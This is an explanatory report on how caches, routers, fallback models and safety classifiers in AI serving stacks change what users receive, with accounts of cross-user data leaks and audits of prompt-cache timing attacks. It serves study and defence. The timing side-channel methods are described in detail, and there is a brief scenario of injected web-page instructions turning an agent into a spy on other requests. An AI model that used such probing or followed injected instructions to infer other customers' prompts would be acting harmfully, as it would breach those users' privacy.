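# How Caches, Routers and Fallback Models Change What a Deployed AI Model Does

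## What happens between a request and a reply, and what safety evaluations test

A *serving stack* is all the software and hardware between a person's request to an AI model and the reply, including the model itself. Caches store earlier work for reuse, routers pick a model for each request, safety classifiers flag risky text, and fallback models answer when the chosen model can't. Operators add most of these parts to save money and time, and a few to prevent harm. These parts matter for AI safety because developers usually test a model on its own, under settings they have picked, while users receive the output of the whole stack.

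This report covers large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, set by training, that store what it has learned. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of those weights. Applications send requests to an *endpoint* (an address plus a model name) rather than directly to a snapshot, and the operator decides what handles them. The model the user chose (the *requested model*) may therefore differ from the model that produced the reply (the *served model*).

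### The path of one request

vLLM Semantic Router is an open-source program that sits in front of a pool of models from different companies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, set out its stages in order, which makes it a convenient stack to follow. Take a customer who asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a jacket after 40 days.

Her request first reaches a *gateway*, a proxy that receives the traffic for many models and forwards it. Whatever lies behind the gateway, the chatbot's software sends a request in the standard format of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and gets a reply in the same format. Some gateways can reply without calling a model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs one that can compute a fingerprint of the entire request together with the provider, the model name and the access credential. If an earlier request had the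 same fingerprint, the gateway can return the earlier reply. A response header, a line of metadata sent with the reply, then reads HIT instead of MISS.

The chatbot's developer can read that header, but the customer can see it only if the developer displays it. The same division holds at almost every later step, so whether "the user" can tell depends on whether the term refers to the person typing or the person who wrote the application.

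The next component is the *safety classifier*, a separate model that flags risky requests or replies. Semantic Router checks for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules) and personal data in parallel with its checks of topic, language and length. The neural checks take 10 to 120 milliseconds. When one of them fires, the operator can have the stack return a canned refusal without sending the request to any language model in the pool. The refusal has the same format as an ordinary reply, including the marker for a finished answer, and the stack sends it word by word if the application asked for streaming. Nobody could tell from the format that a model didn't write it. A researcher who measured a model's refusal rate through such an endpoint would count the stack's refusals as the model's.

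The jacket question raises no alarm, so the stack looks in its *semantic cache*, a store of finished replies to earlier questions. It turns the new question into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of old questions. The old reply goes out when

cos(e_new, e_old) ≥ θ

where e_new and e_old are the two embeddings, cos is the cosine of the angle between them (1 if they point the same way), and θ is a threshold. The operator can set θ differently for different kinds of request. A hit bypasses the model completely. Someone who asked yesterday about returning a coat may thus have fixed today's answer about the jacket, whatever the shop's policy has become since. The developer can tell if the operator adds a header like Cloudflare's. The customer sees a normal answer, perhaps a suspiciously fast one.

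The order of the steps affects which safety checks apply when a reply comes from a cache. Semantic Router runs its safety checks before the cache lookup, so it returns stored replies only to requests that its rules have let through. A gateway outside the provider's system checks its cache before sending a request to the provider. If it finds a stored reply, the request never reaches the provider's classifiers, so the gateway can keep returning a reply from before the provider tightened them until the cache entry expires.

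On a cache miss, the system has to choose a model. A *router* chooses one before any model has answered, while a *cascade* tries a small, cheap model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer looks inadequate. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* that production systems often combine the two. Either way, the customer usually sees a single answer, with no indication of which other models the system considered or tried.

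A developer may be able to see which model replied. Microsoft's *Model router* presents models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others as a single deployment under one name. The reply has the same format as any other, but Microsoft names the model that produced it in a field called "model" and urges developers to log it.

A *fallback* is a second model that answers when a safeguard blocks the requested one, or when that model is overloaded or unavailable. Microsoft's router uses fallbacks by default. Cloudflare's gateway tries models in the order the developer sets, moving to the next after an error or a timeout. Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* gives an example that tries Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and then OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which was trained differently. A header gives the number of the step that succeeded, 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Fallbacks mostly exist for reliability, but one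 can also serve as a safeguard, as it does for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Around this point the stack may also edit the request. Semantic Router can add retrieved documents, passages from earlier conversations, or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's words). In one mode it replaces the developer's system prompt. The model that answers then matches the one in the log, but it receives a different prompt from the one the developer wrote.

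The model still has to process that prompt. For each token it computes intermediate results, called key-value (KV) states, and refers back to them while it writes. A *prompt cache*, or KV cache, keeps these states for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins in exactly the same way, as when a chatbot puts the same long instructions before every question. The cache doesn't store finished replies. OpenAI explains that the model generates a new response each time, and that identical requests may produce different outputs. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the response is identical to what the user would get without the cache. These statements are compatible if "identical" means that the cache doesn't change the probability of any reply, since models normally pick tokens partly at random even without a cache. Both companies report the number of cached tokens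 with each reply, and neither shares caches between customer organisations. Microsoft notes that a router loses the benefit of the cache when it sends consecutive requests to different models.

This description assumes that the prompt cache works correctly, but some caches have faults. *KVGuard* (2026) presents a checker for the KV caches of two serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, and tests it on both real and deliberately injected bugs. A cache fault could give the model the wrong states for its prompt, and a count of cached tokens would not reveal the error.

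The model then computes the reply, but its name does not fully specify how. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a quantised model keeps its name ("Llama-3 70B", say) while its numerical behaviour changes. The engine that translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip can also alter the numbers, even when the weights are unchanged. Configuration mistakes can degrade the model's output too, as in Anthropic's three serving errors of August and September 2025. In all these cases, a log would still show the correct model name.

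The last step is the output check, which may block the draft reply, rewrite it or trigger another attempt. Semantic Router checks the reply for hallucinations (confident false statements), then stores it in the semantic cache to answer the next customer who asks a similar question. Customers can't tell that a reply differs from the model's draft unless the operator adds a notice.

Most of what can happen along this path comes down to three effects. Another model answers, because of a router, a cascade or a fallback. Or a stored answer comes back from a cache of replies. Or the same weights compute something different, because of rounding, the chip, a fault, or text that the stack slipped into the prompt. It's worth keeping them apart because they leave different evidence. A log of served models will expose a switch of model and miss a change in numerical precision. A cache header exposes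 a stored reply and nothing else. (The canned refusal is an awkward case. The simplest treatment is to count it as a very small model that only ever gives one answer.)

### What a safety evaluation tests

A *safety evaluation* is a set of test requests and a rule for scoring the replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual kinds. Benchmarks such as ToxiGen and BBQ measure implicit hate speech and biased answers to questions. Jailbreak tests measure how well a model resists adversarial prompts. Over-refusal tests measure how often it refuses harmless requests, and the guide sets a target of under 5%. In red-teaming, experts in fields such as biosecurity or cybersecurity probe the model by hand.

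Cesarano and Monperrus describe the software for such tests as a gate between training and deployment. It runs benchmarks and adversarial prompts against a candidate version, applies thresholds, and records the evidence for release. Developers publish part of that evidence in a *system card*, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. The tests show only how certain weights behaved under certain conditions, although people read the system card to learn how the model will behave in use.

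A test has to name the model snapshot it used. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months on one widely cited benchmark, so an undated score for "GPT-4" could have been either number. A test also has to name its settings, because they can change the result too. These include temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token, and reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. The system prompt, the available tools and the presence of classifiers can also change the result. A *safeguards-on evaluation* tests the model together with the classifiers and fallback that users meet. Testing the bare model doesn't measure that combined system, but it is still useful because it gives some idea of what happens when the safeguards fail.

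Cesarano and Monperrus write that because guardrails may block, rewrite or retry replies, what users observe may be quite unlike what testers saw when they examined the model alone. They also identify places where configuration alone changes what users get: the gateway's rules about which client receives which version, the rules that split traffic between versions, and the inference engine. An operator can adjust any of these without changing the model, so test results that still describe the model snapshot may no longer describe the service.

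Cesarano and Monperrus go further and argue that an application developer cannot roll back a provider's model, because no version selector exists and the provider can replace the model behind a name. This seems too strong as a general claim. Microsoft lists dated versions of OpenAI's models in its documentation, such as 2025-08-07 for gpt-5, and advises developers who need the same model on every request to pin a version.

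A dated version identifier doesn't always refer to a fixed system. Microsoft adds models to version 2025-11-18 of its router without changing the identifier, though two older versions do stay fixed. The documentation lists OpenAI models up to gpt-5.5, while Microsoft's catalogue entry for the router already includes gpt-6.1-sol and claude-opus-5-5. An evaluation of "model router 2025-11-18" could therefore go out of date while the label stays the same. Even a dated model snapshot fixes only the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent of the lockfile, which in ordinary software records the exact version of every component. It would cover the model, the prompts and the other parts of the system. They expect the hardest part to be the boundary between companies, where the provider controls the versions and customers typically can't keep a copy of the weights.

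Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, conclude more broadly that evaluations should assess the deployment policy, the set of rules by which a system retrieves documents, picks a model, verifies an answer or declines to give one. They define the probability of each kind of failure per request for a whole system in a particular deployment, so the same model has a separate failure rate in each deployment. On this view, a router is a safety policy because it determines which requests get which level of competence and oversight. They also note that a system near its capacity limit may cut the context short or switch off a verifier, which would make its behaviour depend on how busy the service is. The paper mainly argues for this way of accounting for failures, and it warns about the effect of load without measuring it. Testing when demand is low would be a poor way to rule that effect out.

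### The deployed system as a mixture

One formula holds most of this. Let x be a request as the user sends it. Then

P(reply | x) = c(x) · P_cache(reply | x) + (1 − c(x)) · Σ r_i(x) · P_i(reply | x)

The left side is the chance that someone who sends x receives a particular reply. The term c(x) is the chance that x hits a cache of finished replies, and P_cache(reply | x) is the chance that the stored text is this reply, given a hit. The factor 1 − c(x) is the chance of a miss. The sum Σ runs over every model i in the pool. Within it, r_i(x) is the chance that model i answers after a miss, and these chances add up to 1. P_i(reply | x) is the chance that model i, as this stack runs it, gives this reply. Statisticians call this kind of weighted average of probability distributions a *mixture*.

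In the formula, r_i(x) accounts for a switch of model, c(x) and P_cache account for stored answers, and P_i accounts for altered arithmetic or an edited prompt. A test of a single snapshot estimates one P_i under the tester's settings. That estimate is guaranteed to match what users get only if no replies come from the cache, the router always picks that model, and the stack runs the model as the tester did.

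The formula simplifies some things. P_cache depends on what other people asked earlier and what they were shown, so it isn't a property of any model and can change by the hour. In a cascade, the cheap model delivers only answers that pass the quality check, so its P_i has to describe those answers instead of everything the model writes. An output check acts on the whole mixture afterwards. A working prompt cache doesn't appear in the formula because it doesn't change P_i.

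The easiest thing to get wrong is the dependence of r_i on x. Here is an invented example, which ignores the cache. A developer tests a model and finds that it answers 1% of risky requests harmfully. The fallback answers 4% of them harmfully. The fallback receives 10% of all requests but 60% of the risky ones. Someone who knows only the overall share would calculate

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

which looks barely worse than the tested model. But the question concerns risky requests, so the weights have to be the shares among risky requests:

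0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.8%

In whole numbers, suppose that 100,000 requests arrive and 1,000 of them are risky.

| Invented example | All requests | Risky requests | Harmful replies to risky requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested model | 90,000 | 400 | 4 |
| Fallback | 10,000 | 600 | 24 |
| Whole system | 100,000 | 1,000 | 28 |

The test of the main model predicts 10 harmful replies, and the overall share predicts 13. The service produces 28.

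Using the fallback's share of all requests (10%) instead of its share of risky requests (60%) creates an error equal to the difference between those shares times the difference between the two models' harm rates: (60% − 10%) × (4% − 1%), or 1.5 percentage points. The estimate is too low here because the fallback is less safe than the main model. If the fallback instead answered only 0.5% of risky requests harmfully, the estimate would be 0.95%, above the true rate of 0.7%. Testing the main model alone would give 1%, which also overstates the service's risk.

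Lopsided shares like these should be expected wherever a stack sorts requests by risk. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) describes production stacks that already do this, with routers that classify each request, select a model from a mixed pool, and block or steer the requests they flag. If flagged requests go to a fallback, the fallback's traffic will be riskier than average by design. A published figure for its share of total traffic would then be a poor guide to its share of the requests that matter for safety.

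Bhatti and Vaddina define h_i(x) as 1 if model i gives a harmful output on request x and 0 if it doesn't. When each model receives a fixed share of traffic regardless of content, the expected harm is an average of the models' harm rates weighted by those shares, so it can't fall below the rate of the safest model or rise above that of the most harmful one. A router that takes the request into account can produce a rate outside that range. Suppose two models each respond harmfully to 2% of requests, but never to the same ones. The overall rate would be 0% if the router always avoided the model that would respond harmfully and 4% if it always chose that model, though separate tests would show 2% for each model.

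## ChatGPT in March 2023: a cache error shows users other people's data

Calculations about routers and fallbacks assume that people receive the replies to their own requests, but serving stacks have occasionally failed to ensure this. The best-documented failure was in ChatGPT on Monday 20 March 2023, when some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline, traced the fault to the software around a cache, and published a detailed account later that week.

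This cache held account data, not the model's replies or the KV states that a prompt cache keeps. The incident shows that the shared software around a model can expose one user's data to another while the model itself behaves exactly as it did in testing. It isn't evidence that caching changes what a model writes or that prompt caches leak between customers.

### How the connection got out of step

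OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a program that holds data in memory so that a server doesn't have to query its main database for every request. OpenAI's Python server connected to a cluster of Redis machines through an open-source library, redis-py, which kept a pool of open connections. A task took a connection from the pool, sent a request, read the response and put the connection back.

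The library matched responses to requests by their order. Requests went into one queue and responses came out of another. Suppose Anna opens her billing page, and Ben opens his a moment later.

1. Anna's task borrows a connection and asks Redis for her billing details.
2. Something cancels the task after the request has gone out but before the task has read the response.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Anna's details still waiting in it.
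4. Ben's task borrows the same connection and asks for his own details.
5. It reads the first response in the queue, which is Anna's.

A mix-up like this usually just caused a server error, and the user had to try again. But if the leftover data happened to be of the type the second task expected, it got through. That is probably why the leaked data looked natural on the page. Someone who asked for their chat titles got a valid list that belonged to another user.

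At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests. Each request cancelled at the wrong moment could corrupt a connection, so the surge made a rare fault common enough for users to notice. OpenAI doesn't explain what the change was. It says some billing data may also have leaked before 20 March, though it confirmed no instance.

### What leaked, and what OpenAI fixed

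Users saw other people's chat titles, and OpenAI thinks they may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation if both people were active at about the same time. Further investigation showed that between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., a subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who opened the "Manage my subscription" page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some subscription confirmation emails showing a card type and last four digits also went to the wrong people, but full card numbers never leaked.

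OpenAI estimates that the bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. That percentage excludes free users and inactive subscribers. It counts everyone whose details could have reached someone else, though a leak also required another subscriber to open an email or page containing them. OpenAI believes the number of people whose data someone else actually saw is "extremely low", but gives no count.

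OpenAI sent a patch to the maintainers of redis-py, who released a fix, though it may have been incomplete at first. A commenter on flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* reported reproducing the problem in version 4.5.3, where cancelling a command still left its connection open and unsafe to reuse. As a further safeguard, OpenAI had by then added checks that data returned by Redis belonged to the user who requested it. It also improved its logging, searched its logs for messages that had reached the wrong user, and enlarged the Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under extreme load. Users got their chat histories back, except for a few hours.

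### The Italian fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading press reports of the bug. On 30 March 2023 it issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It suspended the order on 11 April, on condition that OpenAI make specified changes. Most of these concerned privacy notices, the legal basis for training on personal data, and age checks rather than the leak.

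The inquiry ended in a €15 million fine, set out in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Only €320,000, about 2% of the total, related to the incident, and that was for not reporting it to the Italian regulator. The regulator set €9 million for failures over transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €5.68 million for OpenAI's failure to run a public information campaign as ordered.

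It is debatable whether OpenAI reported the breach properly. EU law gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the competent authority, unless the breach poses no risk to people. OpenAI reported it to the Irish regulator on 23 March and gave the number of potentially affected users in each country. It was setting up an Irish subsidiary at the time and says it assumed that Ireland would pass the information on. The Italian regulator answered that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU on the day of the leak, so it had to notify Italy directly. The regulator still rated the violation as low in severity. The bug had potentially exposed 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users. The data were of ordinary kinds, and OpenAI had repaired the fault quickly and notified the Irish regulator.

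On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because Italy no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, nine months before Italy imposed the fine, and the court held that a case still pending at that point had to move to Ireland. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and didn't examine the rest, so it never decided whether OpenAI should have reported the leak to Italy.

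PPC Land (2026) notes that such questions now fall, in principle, to the Irish regulator. The Italian authority had sent Ireland only the violations it considered ongoing, which did not include the unreported breach. As of 21 November 2026, the last event in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine against* (2026) was the annulment.

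### Other leaks between users

Companies have confirmed at least three comparable accidents since then. Two involved models' replies, so they are more relevant to what a deployed model's users receive.

| Service and date | What went astray | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Chat titles, possibly first messages, billing details | Connections to a cache of account data |
| Character.AI, December 2024 | Parts of user profiles and chats | Undisclosed; the leak began during a homepage update |
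| Portkey, July 2025 | Stored replies, within a single customer account | A cache of replies |
| Google Vertex AI, September 2025 | New replies from models | Proxies in front of the models |

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. According to *Character.AI Discloses Brief User Data Exposure Incident* (Kim, 2024), the company exposed users' information to other users for about ten minutes while updating the list of featured characters on its homepage. The company said this affected under 0.01% of users. Typically only one section of an account was visible, and if that section was a chat, usually only its first page could be seen.

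*Controversial Chatbot Company Character.AI Appears to Have Accidentally Let Users See Each* reports that users described something more alarming, landing in strangers' accounts with the entire chat history open. Many found themselves in the account of the same person, known as Adrian. Some reportedly tried to delete Adrian's account and deleted their own instead. If true, this suggests that the site was showing people Adrian's pages while still applying their clicks to their own accounts. A cache that served pages built for another user would produce this pattern, but so could other faults, and Character.AI hasn't named the component at fault.

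Portkey runs a gateway that can store replies for reuse. In July 2025, while fixing other caching problems, it introduced a bug that made different requests collide in the cache. Portkey's *Cache Collision (Now Resolved)* (2025) states that no collision crossed from one account to another, and that separate cache namespaces or different metadata also kept requests apart. But an account usually belongs to a company that builds an application, and that company may have thousands of users. If it used neither namespaces nor metadata to separate them, one user could have received a reply meant for another, although Portkey reports no such case.

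The clearest case of new model replies reaching the wrong recipients comes from Vertex AI, the Google service through which businesses use models from Google and other developers. Google discovered the problem, which affected some streamed replies, on 23 September 2025. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) attributes it to internal proxies that mishandled requests with the header "Expect: 100-continue", which a client uses to ask for permission before sending the body of its request. A proxy would then get out of sync with the model's responses and deliver the reply to one request as the reply to a later one. The failure was much like the one in Redis, except that it affected text a model had just written.

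The fault affected Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and several other model families, but not Google's own Gemini models. Google repaired the proxies for Claude by 26 September and the rest by 28 September, and published its notice on 21 October. In the notice, Google referred to "a limited amount of responses" but gave no number or start date. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation. Because the fault was in Google's proxies, a test of the same Claude model through Anthropic's own endpoint would not have detected it.

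Three other reports are unconfirmed. cside, a security vendor that sells a monitoring product, wrote that the Claude API "appears" to have returned other users' replies for a few hours on 5 June 2026. In June 2026 or later, a user of the coding tool Cursor posted *Data Leakage from some one else during (in another language)* after finding unrelated material in an agent's reasoning, but wasn't sure they could reproduce it. The third report, *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, concerns the Gemini API. Its author could reproduce the symptom but couldn't determine the cause.

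These shouldn't be counted as leaks, because language models sometimes produce irrelevant text without drawing on anyone else's data, and the recipient can't easily tell the difference. Someone who receives a stranger's reply can just as easily mistake it for a hallucination and never report it. cside sensibly advises developers to log metadata for each request and response so that they can later distinguish a model's error from another customer's data.

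All of these cases, confirmed or not, look like accidents. Deliberate attacks, such as inferring other people's prompts from response times or planting a bad reply in a semantic cache, are a separate problem.

### Why model tests miss these faults, and which tests find them

In the ChatGPT incident, no test of the model could have helped, because the leaked data never passed through the model on their way to the wrong user. The Vertex AI case is more interesting. Let m be the chance that the stack delivers a reply to somebody else's request, and call that other request x′. Then what a user receives is

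P_received(reply | x) = (1 − m) · P(reply | x) + m · P(reply | x′)

Here P is the mixture of caches and models described earlier. The value of m depends on proxies, connections and other people's traffic, so even a perfect estimate of the model's behaviour contains no information about m.

Scoring the replies for harmful or incorrect content wouldn't help much either, since the harm in a leak depends on who reads the text. A polite, accurate summary of a medical letter would pass any test of content, but showing it to a stranger would be a serious breach.

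A tester is also unlikely to see an error this rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a stack misdelivers one reply in 100,000. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of encountering a misdelivered reply, while a service handling ten million requests a day would produce about 100 of them daily. If the tester were the only user on the system, any swapped replies would be the tester's own.

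Ordinary software tests are much better suited to this. A test can expose the Redis fault without heavy traffic by opening one connection, cancelling a request after sending it, sending a second request on the same connection and checking which answer comes back. It should repeat this with the cancellation at every possible point. An equivalent test for a proxy sends requests with all the headers that the protocol allows, including rare ones, and checks that the next request still gets its own reply. Google says it has added tests and monitoring for its fault.

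A broader test simulates many users at once, each with a unique marker in their account data and prompts, and fails if a marker appears in another user's session. Simulating many users matters because some caching faults don't appear when prompts are sent one at a time. In *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, a customer of the model host Groq described sending 300 requests while raising the number of concurrent users from one to ten. The output was normal with up to four users, but above four the model produced strange tokens and ignored the expected format. Groq traced the problem to its prefix caching (another name for prompt caching) and fixed it. There was no sign of a leak.

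A load test can reveal a fault only if it reaches the load at which the fault appears. In a separate outage, which exposed no data, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new Redis cluster with the wrong connection limit. It had tested the cluster in a staging environment, in a canary release (a trial on a small part of the live service) and by writing production data to the old and new clusters at once. The error went unnoticed because none of these tests came near the limit.

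This is a good reason to check who owns the data in the live service as well. In March 2023, the leaked data got through because it was the right type and nothing compared its owner with the user requesting it. The check OpenAI added afterwards doesn't require anyone to predict which bug will mix up the connections. If it finds a mismatch, the server can return an error, and the user has to reload the page.

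## Prompt caches shared between customers

A prompt cache can leak information even when it works as designed, whereas the accidents described so far happened because something broke. The leak doesn't require sending anyone's text to the wrong person. The information comes from how soon a reply starts, and sometimes from the token counts on the bill.

### What a fast reply gives away

A model can't write the first token of its reply until it has key-value states for the whole prompt. Computing them is called *prefill*. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, divide the wait for that first token into three parts:

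time to first token = gateway time + queueing time + execution time

A cache hit cuts execution time because it skips part of the prefill, and reusing a longer opening saves more time. With a small Llama model on one graphics processor, reusing 2,048 tokens saved about 20 to 40 milliseconds.

Suppose a law firm puts the same 20-page draft contract before every question it asks a model. If the provider shares one cache among all its customers, a rival with a copy of the draft could send it and notice that the model starts replying unusually fast. The rival would learn that someone else had sent the draft recently. The speed would reveal only whether that exact opening is in the cache, not any of the firm's text or replies. That can matter even when the text is public. Sun and Xiao compare the shared cache to a browser cache, which holds public pages but reveals which ones a person visited.

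They measure the strength of the signal as an *advantage* ε, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for certainty. Someone who sees the timing of one request can correctly guess whether it hit the cache with probability (1 + ε)/2. On their unprotected test cluster, the advantage reached 0.98 for long prompts, or 99 correct guesses out of 100.

Whose prompts a user can detect depends on how widely the operator shares the cache. If each user has a separate cache, people can detect only their own earlier prompts. If each organisation has one, colleagues can detect each other's prompts, and so can the customers of any company that serves them all through one account. With a global cache, any user can detect any other user's prompts. As with misdelivered replies, scoring a model's answers wouldn't reveal these leaks.

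### The audit of 17 providers

Customers can't see how widely a provider shares its cache, so Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, inferred it from response times. For each provider, they compared response times for prompts that could have been cached with times for prompts that could not. Their null hypothesis was that both sets of times came from the same distribution, as they would without caching. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of just averages, and rejected the null hypothesis only at p < 10⁻⁸. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 million tests. By varying which account had sent the earlier prompt, they could then tell whether the provider shared the cache per user, per organisation or globally.

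Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers and global sharing at 7, including OpenAI. These counts are probably minimums, because a timing test can miss a cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) later found no significant timing difference at OpenAI even within one account (p = 0.13), although OpenAI's own token counts confirmed that the cache was working.

The audit also found evidence that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The model responded faster to a text whose opening it had already processed, even when the ending was new. In a decoder-only transformer, the states for each token don't depend on later tokens, so the stored states for the opening can be reused. In a bidirectional encoder, they do depend on later tokens, so a new ending would make the stored states useless.

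Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings, and at least five made changes, such as ending global sharing. The open-source engine vLLM received a public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-46570. It also gained an optional *salt*, an extra value in the cache lookup that must be the same in two requests for them to match. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators have to turn the salt on. Without it, a vLLM server shares its prefix cache among all its users.

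### What providers promise now

None of the large providers in the table below describes a cache shared among all customers. They draw the boundary in different places.

| Service | Who can share a prompt cache |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API | One organisation, within one processing region |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | One workspace within an organisation |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organisation |
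| Claude on Google Cloud | One project or one organisation (the documentation conflicts) |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | One subscription |

For Claude on Google Cloud, Google promises that other projects can't use a project's cache, but Anthropic says the Google-managed service separates caches only by organisation. Anthropic's page may be more recent, since Google's covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The conflict matters to companies that run several projects, and any that rely on projects to keep clients apart should ask which policy applies. Microsoft says Azure separates caches by subscription, which is also narrower than a whole company if the company has several subscriptions.

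OpenAI also lets developers divide the cache more finely by attaching a separate cache key to each customer's requests, which it now recommends partly to "help prevent cache-hit probing across users". The documentation page mostly describes the benefit as separate cache *accounting*, and it warns that a request billed at the cached rate won't necessarily reuse stored states or run faster. If the keys separated only the accounting, they would hide cache hits in the token counts but not in the response times. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI says the key separates cache reuse, which suggests that it separates more than the accounting, but a developer with privacy-sensitive customers would want a clearer guarantee.

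### Gateways that pool their customers

All these boundaries separate customers only if a single party uses each account. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, normally forwards its customers' requests under its own credentials, so the provider sees one large organisation. Fahey tested whether this defeats the provider's cache isolation.

The study tested one model from each of three providers, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, in November and December 2025. Fahey acted as both customers, using random text that nobody else would have sent. Requests went directly to the provider, through OpenRouter's shared account, or through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. Fahey tested each route with the two customers on the same account and on different accounts, which made six arrangements. For each arrangement, Fahey collected 250 pairs of measurements and examined timing and the cached-token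 counts that some providers return.

| Provider | Different accounts, direct | Different customers, OpenRouter's account | Different customers, own keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groq | No sharing found | Hits in 100% of tests, from token counts | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing found from timing (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Hits in 4.8% of tests, from token counts | No sharing found |

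Pooling undid the isolation, clearly at Groq and Fireworks. The Groq result is more worrying because the cached-token count in the reply was enough to reveal the sharing, even though the timing difference fell short of the threshold.

The OpenAI result is weaker than Fahey's summary implies. The paper's own rule requires hits in more than half of the tests, and OpenAI's rate was only 4.8%. Fahey counts it anyway because random text can't match by accident, which is a fair argument that some sharing took place. But when both requests came from the same OpenRouter customer, the OpenAI tests passed the 50% mark. Something therefore prevented sharing between different customers most of the time, and the paper doesn't identify what it was.

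When Fahey tested Groq directly with one account, cached prompts took longer on average than new ones (0.77 seconds against 0.46), and the difference still passed the 10⁻⁸ threshold. The test detects any difference, whether faster or slower, so a tiny p-value doesn't prove that caching caused it. Fahey also notes that random prompts don't show how often real customers' prompts would match, and that other models or providers could behave differently. The comparison across arrangements is stronger evidence than any single timing result, since the sharing appeared with pooled credentials and disappeared when customers used their own.

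Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after Fahey granted access. OpenRouter's mid-2026 guide to prompt caching explains how the gateway keeps a conversation with the same provider so that the cache stays useful, but doesn't mention keeping customers' caches separate at that provider. Customers can protect themselves by supplying their own provider keys, though they lose some of the convenience of a gateway. Fahey would prefer that gateways pass on an identifier for each customer and that providers use it to divide the cache. At the time, OpenAI's cache key only influenced which server handled a request. The newer version of the key looks much closer to what Fahey asked for, if gateways use it.

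Sun and Xiao think the account is the wrong boundary for sharing a cache, even without a gateway. An AI agent sends requests that no person reviews, and instructions hidden in a web page could make it spy on other requests in the same account. Someone who steals a key can normally run up charges, but with a shared cache they can also learn about the owner's prompts. Sun and Xiao propose isolating every request unless its sender opts into a group.

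### How much an outsider could learn

Pennas and colleagues measured the timing gap between cache hits and misses on models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap widened with longer shared openings and larger models, narrowed on faster chips, and nearly vanished under heavy load, when requests spent most of their time in the queue. Sun and Xiao also found that queueing delays of seconds hid hits of 2,048 tokens on their cluster, while hits of 16,384 tokens were almost always detectable.

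The noise of a busy commercial service may not hide timing differences, though. Sun and Xiao sent their own requests to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs, some with a very long new prompt and some with only 64 tokens. The time to the first token distinguished the two with an advantage of 0.79 at OpenAI and 0.99 or more at the others, so large differences in prefill work are easy to detect from outside. Unrelated requests sent just afterwards showed no effect beyond measurement noise. This suggests that on these services a cache hit is visible only to whoever sends the matching text, not to other users of the same machines.

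Matching the text is the hard part, because a hit requires an identical opening of at least 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models, or 512 on the newest Claude models. A wrong guess reveals only that that exact text wasn't in the cache. Each guess is also cached, so a later hit on the same text may come from the earlier guess rather than from another customer's prompt.

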